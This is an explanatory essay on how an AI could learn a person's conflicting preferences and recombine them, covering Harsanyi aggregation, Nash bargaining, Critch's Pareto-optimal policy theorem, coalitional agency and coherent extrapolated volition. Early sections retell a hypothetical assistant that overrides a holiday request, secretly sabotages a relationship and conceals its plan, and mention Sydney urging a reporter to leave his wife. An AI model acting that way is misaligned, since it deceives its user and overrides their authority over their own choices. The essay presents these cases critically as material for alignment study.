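# Learning and recombining a person's preferences: how faithful the result is to the original request

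## What it means to recombine a person's preferences

People often want conflicting things, and their requests reflect how they happened to resolve the conflict. An AI system recombines a person's preferences when it learns each of the conflicting wants separately, then combines them in the person's place using a different procedure. The result may suit the person better than what they asked for, or it may be something they would have turned down.

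Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) give a hypothetical example of how recombining a person's preferences can go wrong in *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A user asks an AI assistant to help choose a destination for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user stays in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, that staying with a friend for a while would cure the fear, and that someone less egoistic would make a better partner. It decides that the user "actually" wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible so that the couple will fall out.

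The story is fiction, and several things go wrong in it at once. The assistant claims to know motives that the user never stated. It weighs those motives by its own method, with far more computation than the user had, and acts on the result instead of the request. Then it conceals all this, because the plan works only if the user expects a decent hotel. An assistant that did the same weighing but only told the user its conclusion would be intrusive but much less alarming, so the story doesn't show that recombination is wrong in itself. The story is useful because each inference in it is the kind a perceptive friend might draw, yet together they lead from a question about holidays to a sabotaged relationship.

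### Parts, beliefs and an internal aggregation

The story is based on a toy model of a person. The model has a set of parts, each with its own goals, motivations or preferences. A part might be as simple as a liking for quiet. The parts share a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what leads to what. An aggregation mechanism, written Σ, uses those beliefs to turn the parts' preferences into actions. Kulveit and Hadshar add that thinking of the parts as agents is only sometimes helpful.

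Requests come from the internal aggregation. Recombination keeps the parts but replaces the aggregation with a procedure that the AI runs. The two authors compare this to replacing a simple majority vote with a more efficient bargaining scheme, or to giving a committee longer to talk. A "refined preference" is the output of this procedure, whether the system bargained among the parts or simulated the person thinking for longer.

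A part "wants" something in the sense that it ranks outcomes. A utility function expresses that ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formalizes this idea for rules that govern automated decisions, such as whom a runaway trolley should spare. It models one individual as having several "priorities" about how the rule should behave. Each priority has its own utility function and ranks all the possible rules. The ranking is complete (it covers any two rules, though it may tie them) and transitive (if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C). The familiar model of a person with one utility function is the special case with one priority.

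Keeping a person's priorities separate preserves information that a single score loses. Flanigan and Si contrast two people who cannot decide. One must choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother, and strong priorities pull in opposite directions. The other must choose between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, and no priority bears on the choice. If both are forced to pick, a system that records only their answers may register the same wavering in each. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry about people who hold several layers of preference at once, such as someone who takes on more work to support their family and then has less to give them. It warns that methods that combine the layers into one objective favour whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimise.

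*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) compares one person's mind to a committee. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many rankings into one decision, normally takes each individual's preferences as given. The paper instead treats those preferences as the product of many conflicting social influences, combined inside one head. It then borrows Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Applied to one person, the theorem limits how consistent their choices can be, which fits the known fact that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Because this is an argument by analogy, it makes the committee model credible but doesn't show how many parts a given person has.

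Kulveit had been working on the question since 2018, when he published *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. In it he gave his best guess about how minds work, warning that he had no formal training in neuroscience, and argued that a utility function probably describes a mind's subsystems better than it describes the whole. His example was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate or defect. In general, no well-behaved preference explains the sequence of joint results as the choices of one agent, although each player may have a clear preference.

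The 2018 post then listed four things that "aligning" an AI with such a mind could mean. The AI could follow what the mind outputs without being asked; follow what it outputs when asked; learn the whole system, including the aggregation; or aim at something more indirect, such as trying to do what the human wants it to do. Kulveit argued that an AI that picks the questions has some power over the answers, because a carefully worded question can elicit a response from one subsystem and not another. One commenter wrote that aligning with a collection of agents is "not too hard" once there is a reasonable way to divide utility fairly between them. But in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit says that a good mathematics of agents made of agents is still missing. He wants one that could distinguish an "internal dictatorship", where a person suppresses many of their own motives, from an arrangement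 in which the parts cooperate.

### Three readings of "what the person wants"

In the toy model, "what the person wants" can mean at least three things: the output of the person's own aggregation, what the individual parts want, or the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no part worse off and at least one better off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change is possible. The same terms apply to groups, with people in place of parts.

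The readings differ because people have inner conflicts and settle them imperfectly. The person's own aggregation gives one answer, but that answer carries the limits of the process behind it, such as options that never came to mind or a motive that was strong that morning. The parts, taken separately, give several answers and no instruction for choosing among them. Pareto optimality rules out any outcome that could be improved for one part without making another worse off, but it seldom leaves only one outcome. A typical problem has many Pareto-optimal outcomes, some of them bad. *AI and the Sense of Self* (2022) gives an example from a two-player game in which one of the optimal states leaves a player with a negative payoff, and concludes that the standard can admit "grossly unfair" results. An assistant that promises a Pareto-optimal outcome therefore still needs a rule for choosing among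 the optimal ones, and the person never chose that rule.

Treating the person's request as final also has dangers. In a companion to the holiday story, Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks for help with being more productive at work. The assistant notices that friends, family, sports and art all compete with work for the user's attention. If the user stopped caring about them, they would give work more of it, at least for a while. The assistant may well understand that this isn't what the user "really" wants, but it follows the request anyway. Unlike the holiday assistant, which overrode the request to serve the person's parts, this one damages some of those parts to carry out the request.

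The essay also claims that an AI which follows only the output of a human aggregation process will systematically neglect some parts, because these processes represent preferences imperfectly. Its example is voting, which is a fair analogy, but it doesn't measure how badly an ordinary person's decisions serve their own motives, and the case for recombination depends heavily on how large that loss is.

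One commenter proposed dropping the guesswork and having the AI follow two orders, "do what I said" and "do not damage". Kulveit answered that doing what someone said is roughly the same as aligning with the output of their aggregation. Understanding any non-trivial request takes a fairly complex model of what the words mean, and a strong learner will work out why the person said them anyway. He is right that following the request is one of the readings, so it doesn't avoid the need to choose among them. But a system can know why someone asked for something and still not act on those reasons.

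In 2023 Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, declared its love to a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that he also wanted a shocking story that his peers would remember, which he got. On a reading that counts the second preference, the chatbot served him rather well. Kulveit and Hadshar use the case to argue that almost any behaviour passes as alignment when nobody has said which reading applies, not to claim that Sydney was well aligned.

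### Where the request stands among the possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, described six things an AI might follow, mostly for one person and one AI agent, and found problems with each. His list does not divide the person into parts.

| Target | What the agent does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did |
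| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People form misinformed, irrational or harmful intentions |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone must correct the preferences that people actually show, and an informed person can still want to harm themselves |
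| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, like theft |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who may pick them |

A request belongs in the first two rows, because its wording is an instruction and what the person meant by it is an expressed intention. Revealed preferences are similar, since behaviour is also an output of the internal aggregation, but over many occasions and without words. All three describe the person as they appear from the outside.

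The refined preference is closest to the fourth row but doesn't quite fit it. Gabriel defines informed preferences by what the person knows and how well they reason about means to their ends. Someone could know every relevant fact, reason perfectly, and still settle inner conflicts by following the majority of their motives. The result would still count as an informed preference, but recombination would replace it, because recombination changes the rule for settling conflicts as well as the information that goes in. (Proposals to follow what a person would want after long reflection, known as extrapolated volition, can change both.) Gabriel's objection to the fourth row also applies here, because refined preferences, like informed ones, require a "corrective lens" over the preferences we observe. We never observe a refined preference directly. It exists only as the output of a procedure,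 and would have been different if the procedure had been.

The last two rows are less closely related to recombining preferences, since what is good for someone, or right, need not depend on what any part of them wants. Gabriel favoured principles that combine several of these elements, and his later work gave more attention to other people's claims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argue that an AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes. Both changes matter when other people have a stake in the outcome, but neither addresses conflicts among a single user's preferences. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, return to such conflicts, which they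 call "intrapersonal dilemmas". Their examples include weighing a person's well-being now against their well-being in the long run.

### Three ways to be faithful to a request

How far a result departs from a request depends on whether it was supposed to follow the person's words, serve their purpose in choosing those words, or preserve their authority. Preserving their authority means that the person still makes the decision, whatever the assistant finds out or proposes.

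Midas's wish was granted as he worded it, but it didn't serve his purpose. Who has the authority to decide is a separate matter, because an assistant could understand someone's purpose exactly and still decide for them. In a comment on Kulveit and Hadshar's self-unalignment essay, a reader argued that thinking and arguing about values is itself part of what people value, so leaving such decisions to people should be one of the AI's final goals, not just a means to good results. Some designers already build systems that leave these decisions to the user. *InnerPond* (2026) describes a system that models a user's inner voices in some detail as separate AI agents. While thinking about a career decision, the user can arrange the agents and have them talk to one another, and the user settles matters between them.

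The horrible hotel departs from the request's wording, its purpose and the user's authority to choose, but not equally. Most of the wording survives, since the hotel is a destination and the partner is coming along; only "nice" is lost. The purpose is lost on any ordinary reading. The assistant also made the choice itself, when the user had only asked for help in choosing. If it had instead said openly that the user seemed unhappy and might think about the relationship before booking anything, it would have strayed far from the wording but left the user's authority intact. A single score for departure, the gap between the refined preference and the request, can therefore mislead. Nor is a large departure automatically paternalism, which depends on overriding or bypassing the person's choice for their own good.

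### A worked example

The holiday story is too extreme to calculate with, so here is a milder, invented example. A person planning a week away has three parts. Quiet wants rest, Thrift wants to save money, and Company wants time with the person's partner. The numbers give each part's utility for each of four possible holidays.

| Holiday (invented example) | Quiet | Thrift | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
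| Seaside with partner | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| City break with partner | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Solo retreat | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Lake house with partner | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Each column ranks the holidays for one part. Some procedures for combining the parts, but not all, also require the assumption that a point for Quiet is worth the same as a point for Thrift.

The person considers only two of the four options, the seaside and the city, and chooses between them by an internal majority vote. The seaside scores 6 to the city's 5 on both Quiet and Company, while the city scores 9 to the seaside's 5 on Thrift. The seaside wins by two parts to one, and the person asks the assistant to book a week there with their partner.

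A majority vote ignores strength of preference, so Thrift's four-point loss counted no more than Quiet's one-point gain. That alone doesn't make the vote a mistake. Moving from the seaside to the city would not be a Pareto improvement, because Quiet and Company would each lose a point. The vote did not include the solo retreat or the lake house.

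## The case for learning the parts and recombining them

In the example, the lake house suits every part of the person better than the seaside does (7 to 6 for Quiet, 6 to 5 for Thrift and 7 to 6 for Company). The person asked for the seaside because the lake house never came up in the vote. An assistant that books the seaside follows the request, but no part of the person would choose the seaside after considering all four holidays, so it is unclear who benefits.

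People often decide in a hurry, from only a few options. A majority vote among their parts also doesn't count how strongly each part prefers an option, so the same part can lose year after year, as Thrift does if Quiet and Company usually agree. The main argument for recombination is that a procedure with more time, more options and a better rule could reduce both problems. If it finds an outcome that every part ranks above the original choice, no part has reason to object.

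In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar describe two ways to act on this idea besides replacing the person's aggregation. An AI could make every available Pareto improvement and leave the rest alone. Or several AIs could each learn one human's preferences and negotiate with one another. Researchers have tested this second arrangement with real negotiating agents, and a later section covers it. Whether anyone can identify a person's parts is a separate dispute, so for now we assume that the table of scores for Quiet, Thrift and Company is correct.

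### What each procedure picks

Run on the same scores, the main procedures disagree about where the person should go.

| Procedure | Seaside | City break | Solo retreat | Lake house | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (head-to-head wins) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Solo retreat |
| Sum of scores, equal weights | 17 | 19 | 21 | 20 | Solo retreat |
| Sum of scores, Thrift's scale halved | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 17 | Lake house |
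| Nash product, measured from zero | 180 | 225 | 100 | 294 | Lake house |
| Pareto improvement on the seaside? | (the request) | No | No | Yes | Lake house |

The first row keeps the person's own rule and only lengthens the list of options. The solo retreat beats each of the other three by two parts to one because it scores 10 on both Quiet and Thrift. It scores 1 on Company, the lowest score any option gets on any part. So under the mildest-sounding recombination, in which the person just thinks for longer by their usual method, they end up travelling without the partner they asked to go with. The fault in their rule did little harm when the choice was between two similar holidays, but it did more once the options were more varied.

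#### Adding the scores

Adding utilities takes account of the strength of each part's preferences. With equal weights, the solo retreat still beats the lake house, 21 to 20. The best-known argument for adding utilities rather than combining them another way is a theorem about individuals and society that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which also applies to the parts of a person.

The theorem concerns prospects, meaning options whose results may be uncertain. It assumes that each part's preferences and the overall preferences obey expected utility theory, so that a prospect is worth the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. One of the theory's requirements is Independence. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states it, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is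 better. The theorem also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for every part, it is at least as good overall. Harsanyi derived from these assumptions that the overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions.

If two prospects have the same utility for every part, they have the same utility for the whole, so overall utility depends only on the parts' utilities. An even gamble between two prospects has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each part and for the whole. A function of the parts' utilities that always preserves this averaging must be linear, so overall utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant.

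Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. Equal weights favour the solo retreat, but raising Company's weight by a fifth puts the lake house ahead of it. If Quiet instead counts for only a quarter as much as the others, the city break wins with 15.25 to the lake house's 14.75. Only the seaside loses under every set of weights, because the lake house beats it on every count. The theorem therefore gives a firm reason against the person's request but very little guidance on what to replace it with.

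Scale is also a problem, because a utility function and the same function doubled describe identical preferences, so somebody must pick one version for each part before adding them. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this explicit for coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In the holiday example, halving Thrift's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lake house then wins by 17 to 16. The lake house wins whenever Thrift's scores are reduced to less than three quarters of their original size. A designer might try to be neutral by rescaling every part's scores to run from 0 for its worst holiday to 10 for its best. That puts the solo retreat back in front, 20 to 16, so even this convention affects whether the partner comes along.

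Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount a related complaint from the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised Harsanyi's results in 1977 and 1986 as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorem record how someone chooses between gambles, and treating them as amounts of good that can be meaningfully added up requires a further argument. That step may be easier to accept within one person than across society, since people weigh rest against money all the time. But they do so with the same internal aggregation that recombination is meant to replace.

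Small errors seem to do limited damage. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that when the Pareto conditions hold only approximately, the overall utility function is still close to a weighted sum. The gap is at most half the amount by which the conditions are allowed to fail. An AI that occasionally misses a point on which all the parts agree would still be roughly adding up utilities. However, the result doesn't protect against wrong weights, and it assumes that no parts are missing.

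#### Bargaining from a fallback

Nash bargaining removes the scale problem. John Nash set it out in 1950 for two people who can gain by agreeing. Each party has a disagreement point, the utility it gets if the talks fail. The solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If all three parts get zero without an agreement, the lake house scores 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 and the solo retreat only 10 × 10 × 1 = 100. Halving Thrift's scale halves every product, so the order stays the same, as it would for any rescaling of any part.

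Multiplying also protects whichever part stands to get least, because one very low score drags down the whole product. This is why the solo retreat falls from first place to last. But multiplying violates Harsanyi's Independence condition. Suppose the person draws lots, with a one-in-five chance of the solo retreat and otherwise the lake house. The average scores are 7.6, 6.8 and 5.8, and their product is about 299.7, which is higher than the product for either holiday. A procedure that ranks prospects by expected utility would never rank a lottery above both of its prizes. Some people will see this as a defect, and others as a reasonable way for parts with opposed wants to share the risk.

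The disagreement point matters a great deal, but it is unclear what it should be for one person, who usually has no contract covering what happens if their motives fail to agree. Zero is convenient for arithmetic. Staying at home might be more realistic, but it costs nothing, so its Thrift score could well be higher than that of every holiday. No trip would then be an improvement for Thrift, and the bargaining would end with the person staying at home. A third candidate is the request itself, which is what the person will get if the assistant proposes nothing.

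#### Improving on the request

With the seaside as the disagreement point, only the lake house benefits every part, so Nash bargaining and Pareto improvement give the same answer. The city break fails for the reason already given, and the solo retreat would lower Company's score by five points. An assistant that limits itself to Pareto improvements on the request needs only each part's ranking, not weights or a common scale. It also stays fairly close to what the person said, since they still go away for a week with their partner. This procedure is the easiest to defend and provides the strongest case for recombination.

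The case for recombining depends on having found all the parts. Suppose the person once promised to visit an old friend who lives by the sea, and this promise acts as a fourth part, worth 8 at the seaside and 2 at the lake. Moving to the lake house now lowers one part's score by six points, so no Pareto improvement on the request remains. The seaside now has the higher sum, 25 to 22, and the higher Nash product, 1,440 to 588. The lake still wins only under majority vote, by three parts to one.

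An assistant that didn't know about the promise would have confidently chosen the lake, because it would have calculated that everyone gained. Adding a part to the model can remove Pareto improvements but never create them. An assistant whose model has too few parts will therefore see more ways to improve on a request than really exist, and the only sign that it has missed something might be that the person still prefers the seaside.

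### A committee whose members all have vetoes

The fourth part effectively vetoed the lake house. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, built a general account of preferences out of such vetoes. He began with a person who prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to any of these. This person always refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent person would trade back and forth, so this isn't indifference. Nobody can exploit these preferences by leading the person through a circle of trades and charging a small amount for each one. But no single utility function over pizzas describes them.

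A committee of two can represent a person's preferences about pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni and ignores mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and ignores pepperoni. The committee accepts a change only if it makes neither member worse off. Wentworth showed that a committee with this rule can represent any preferences without cycles. Each member corresponds to one dimension of a space, and the options are placed so that one is higher than another in every dimension exactly when the person prefers it. If the number of options is finite, a finite number of members is enough.

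In the holiday example, the committee's choice depends on where it starts. If the person has booked the seaside, all three parts accept a move to the lake house. If they have booked the city break, they keep it, because Thrift would veto the lake house and Company would veto the solo retreat. If they have booked the solo retreat, they keep that too, because Quiet would veto any change. The committee gets stuck on three of the four holidays, and the same person starting from the seaside would never reach two of them.

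This is why vetoes favour the status quo. They protect every part from loss, but they also protect the existing arrangement, even if it came about by accident or suits one part very well and the others badly. It is hard to decide what an assistant should treat as the current state. A system that fills in a default booking before consulting the parts could make that booking the status quo without anyone noticing.

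Wentworth thought real people might work roughly like this. Their choices often depend on how they arrived at a situation. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He proposed that human behaviour approximates that of a committee of utility maximisers, but left the model's treatment of uncertainty as an open problem. One reader objected that a person struggling with weak will looks more like a tug-of-war between groups of motives than a committee that must agree unanimously. Another suggested that the committee for a given decision includes only the parts of a person strong enough to block it. This suggestion makes the model more plausible but harder to test.

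If the committee picture is right, a weighted sum produces preferences the person does not have. It ranks the lake house above the city break by 20 to 19, although the person as a committee has no preference between them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, let both the individuals and the group leave some comparisons open, and found that a set of weighted sums replaces the single one. An assistant could act when all the weightings in its set give the same ranking and ask the person when they do not. The parts themselves may also be undecided. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, require the group to respect agreement that includes members who reserve judgment, and find that each combination of the members' possible utility functions then yields its own weighted sum.

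### When the parts believe different things

The parts of a person can disagree about facts as well as about what matters. For example, one part may expect a week with their partner to end in an argument, while another expects it to go well. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what Pareto optimality requires of a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs. He had in mind nations, and couples who share a household robot. The result extends to any number of parties, and the mathematics also applies if those parties are parts of one person.

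At each step, the machine receives an observation and then chooses an action. A policy specifies the machine's action after any history of observations and actions. Each party has a utility function and its own probabilities for how the world will respond and what the machine will observe. The parties know each other's beliefs and agree on a policy in advance. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on the utility each party expects from it, calculated from that party's own beliefs.

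Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and summing to one, such that the machine at each step chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability the first party gave to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party now expects from the action. The second party's terms are defined the same way. So a party's influence at any moment is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the observations.

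The proof first shows that if the machine may choose between plans at random, any mixture of achievable results is also achievable, so the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape (one with no dents). Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Critch then imagined a hidden coin that decides which party has the right beliefs about the world and the correct utility function, with probabilities equal to the weights. To do well without seeing the coin, a machine must use Bayes' rule to update its guess about the result as evidence comes in, and this update shifts the weights.

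Suppose that only Thrift and Company are choosing the holiday, that they start with equal weights, and that five household bills arrive. Thrift had given each bill a probability of 0.8, and Company had given each 0.4. Each bill doubles the ratio of Thrift's weight to Company's, so after five bills Thrift outweighs Company by 32 to 1. With equal weights, the city break wins with a score of 14 to the lake house's 13. The solo retreat ties with the city break after two bills and wins from the third. Company ends up with its worst holiday because it was worse at predicting bills.

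When the parties share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay where they started and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. When beliefs differ, fixed weights miss possible gains. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this plan, because the colour has no effect on how much either of them enjoys cake. Critch and Russell checked every fixed weighting, including those that produce ties, and found that at least one person always expects less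 than 27.

The shared policy is in effect a bet, because it shifts weight toward the better predictor. Critch suggested that if a person's mind behaves roughly like a Pareto optimal mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, this shift might feel from the inside like discovering the answer to a moral question. He offered this as an interpretation, without evidence that minds work this way.

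Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the theorem into a working agent and tested it on such a bet. The agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that a move would fail one time in five. In a world with no slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second party's weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8. By the ninth frame, after eight successes in a row, the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned toward goal 1. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first party had given that no chance of happening, so its weight dropped to zero immediately and permanently.

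Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from every stage of the journey. The party that wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Unlike a nation or a business partner, a part of a person cannot leave, though its dissatisfaction may show in other ways, such as resentment or worry about money during a holiday. The experiment confirms that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts in a small artificial world with two parties and known beliefs, a setting quite different from a person's motives.

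### Parts that would gain by exaggerating

All the procedures so far take the parts' scores as given. Critch listed honesty among the unsolved problems, noting that a party might overstate how well it could do without a deal to get better terms. Nash bargaining is easy to exploit this way. If Thrift claims that it would get 3 without an agreement when it would really get 0, the city break's product becomes 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 and the lake house's becomes 7 × 3 × 7 = 147, so the city break wins and Thrift gets 9 instead of 6. The equal-weight sum is just as easy to exploit. Company could avoid the solo retreat by giving the lake house a 9, which raises the lake house's total to 22.

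A 2025 proposal called coalitional agency focuses on this problem. It treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate. On this view, the smaller agents should not merge into a single maximiser of their summed utility. Suppose two agents each value cake in proportion to its size. If they merge and the merged agent gives one of them more weight, that one gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so a tiny advantage on either side is enough for that side to get everything. The two could toss a coin for control, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the deal. Once merged, neither can protect its own interests.

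The alternative is a procedure in which each part does best by being honest, which economists call incentive-compatible. In the classic example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so the cutter has good reason to make the pieces equal. For the holidays, Company, Quiet and Thrift could each strike one option off the list, in that order. Company would remove the solo retreat, Quiet the city break and Thrift the seaside, leaving the lake house. No part could do better by striking off anything other than its least favourite of the remaining options. If Quiet removed the lake house or the seaside instead, Thrift would keep the city break, which is Quiet's worst holiday. This result depends on these particular scores, and no general procedure works this well for every problem.

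In coalitional agency, the parts also bargain over ways of making decisions rather than individual outcomes, because they cannot foresee every decision they will face and need methods that carry over to new situations. For example, they might put each part in charge of one kind of decision, or pick at random whose choice prevails. In a fuller version, the parts settle factual disagreements through a prediction market, where those with better forecasts gain influence, much as in Critch's theorem. They bid in auctions to carry out plans, and they vote on values because no later event can show whose values were correct. The proposal is still a sketch and has no finished formal theory.

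Its critics answer that the cake example proves less than it seems to, because agents who value cake in proportion to its size should accept a fair gamble for all of it, and agents who get less from each extra slice would share the cake if the simple sum of their utilities were maximised. They also argue that a coalition that wants no wasted gains will tend to act as if it were maximising some weighted sum anyway. Both points hold for idealised parties who know each other's utilities and keep their word, but coalitional agency is about parties who may not do either.

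Whether a part of a person can lie depends on how the AI learns about it. If the AI infers someone's motives from their behaviour, no part reports anything. If it asks the person directly, whichever motive is strongest at the time will shape the answer, and a person who knows that strong feelings get more weight will soon learn to report strong feelings. If it simulates each part as a separate agent and lets them argue, those agents could learn to exaggerate on their own.

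### Unequal computation and lost influence

Kulveit and Hadshar describe bargaining with more computation for every part as a partial solution that could turn out badly. Their main worry is that the parts may not benefit equally, because some values are harder to compute than others. A system can quickly compare the prices of ten thousand holidays, but even after a lot of computation it can only guess how a week away will affect a relationship. With more computation, Thrift becomes quick and exact while Company stays vague. If the procedure gives more weight to precise scores than to vague ones, it will favour saving money more than before, even though the person cares no more about money.

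Markets may make the problem worse. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the natural currency between computations that stand for different values is the amount of computation spent. Values that take little computation could then gain a larger share, or complicated values could come under pressure to simplify. They expect markets to be part of a solution, but with rules and regulators, since traders can also collude. They apply a related warning to systems that learn a person's parts, aggregation and beliefs together in one large model. The goals such a system ends up with may depend more on which features were easy to represent and scale up than on what the person originally wanted.

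Part of this worry has a technical answer. If extra computation only inflates a part's scores, Nash bargaining is unaffected. Doubling Thrift's scores puts the solo retreat five points ahead of the lake house when the scores are added, but it doesn't change the order of the Nash products. Limiting the system to Pareto improvements on the request also helps, because a part that is easy to compute then can't gain at another's expense. A cautious system could also require a larger gain for the parts it understands least, and leave the booking unchanged if the gain for Company might be noise. But better thinking also turns up new options and reasons, and it may turn up more of them for Thrift, which no choice of scale can correct.

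A commenter on the essay was less worried, arguing that any way of modelling a person's preferences, including their preferences about their preferences, will have several stable end points, and that any method said to have only one must depend on an unstated choice. The commenter thought many of those end points were good, so people need a process they can trust by their own standards. Kulveit answered that he was less concerned about having many possible endings than about setting off a process that nobody understands. He would trust a group of humans shut away for thousands of years to deliberate, but not a succession of ever more powerful language models, each deciding how to train the next. The commenter accepted this. The designer must still show that a given process deserves trust, and none of the theorems above can establish that.

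The other main objection is to Critch's theorem, which Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel". A part can lose influence over what the person values merely because it was poor at predicting events. For example, a part that fears flying may be terrible at predicting crashes, but its wish to stay alive shouldn't count for less each time a plane lands safely. The parts might also have to divide limited computation between working out what they value and modelling the world. Parts with simple values would then have more left for prediction and would keep gaining weight.

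Critch's defence is that every party expects to gain from the bet when the deal is made, so the terms are fair even to the one that loses. He also suggested that parties could trade information first, perhaps giving up some weight in exchange for better beliefs. The weights stop shifting to the extent that the parties come to agree about the facts. The toy model in *The self-unalignment problem* already gives all the parts one shared world model. If that is accurate, the weights never start to shift, and the cruelty arises in a different model of the mind, in which parts keep separate beliefs even after learning what the others think.

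The defence works better for nations than for motives. Nations can sign a treaty before the evidence comes in, but the parts of a person never agreed to let their standing depend on bills or weather. The cake bet also yields less than Alice and Bob expect. Each expects 27, or 54 in all, but whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake would give them 40 between them. Each expects to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. That may be their own business if they are strangers, but if they are parts of the same person, an outsider would probably tell them to share the cake.

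An assistant could do roughly that by using the best available forecast on behalf of every part and keeping the weights fixed. The result would sometimes not be Pareto optimal by the parts' own beliefs, and a stubborn part might object that it had been denied a bet it was sure it would win. But its values would not lose influence because its beliefs were mistaken. The weights would still need a justification. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit hopes for a theory that would also express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for the parts' values to change fairly, neither of which Pareto optimality can express.

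## The case for following what the person would want on reflection

Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems both leave the starting weights open, so someone has to choose them. One view is that the person should choose them, but as they would if they knew more and had thought for longer than when they made the request. The assistant would work out what they would then want and act on that. This seems like common sense in simple cases. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants water, and no sensible helper would pass them the bleach.

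### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the best-known version of this view in AI safety. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, but says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. A helper who knows where it is could tell Fred, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him box B. The helper could also secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred would then get both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but would never learn that he had guessed wrong.

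Yudkowsky calls the procedure for finding a person's volition a dynamic. It takes facts about Fred's mind and the world and works out what an altered Fred would choose. For a single person, the main alterations are that Fred knows more, thinks faster and better, and is more the person he wishes he were. The third matters most for inner conflict. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of his volition. A bargain among Fred's parts would have given the hatred some weight, whereas this procedure first reduces it according to Fred's ideals.

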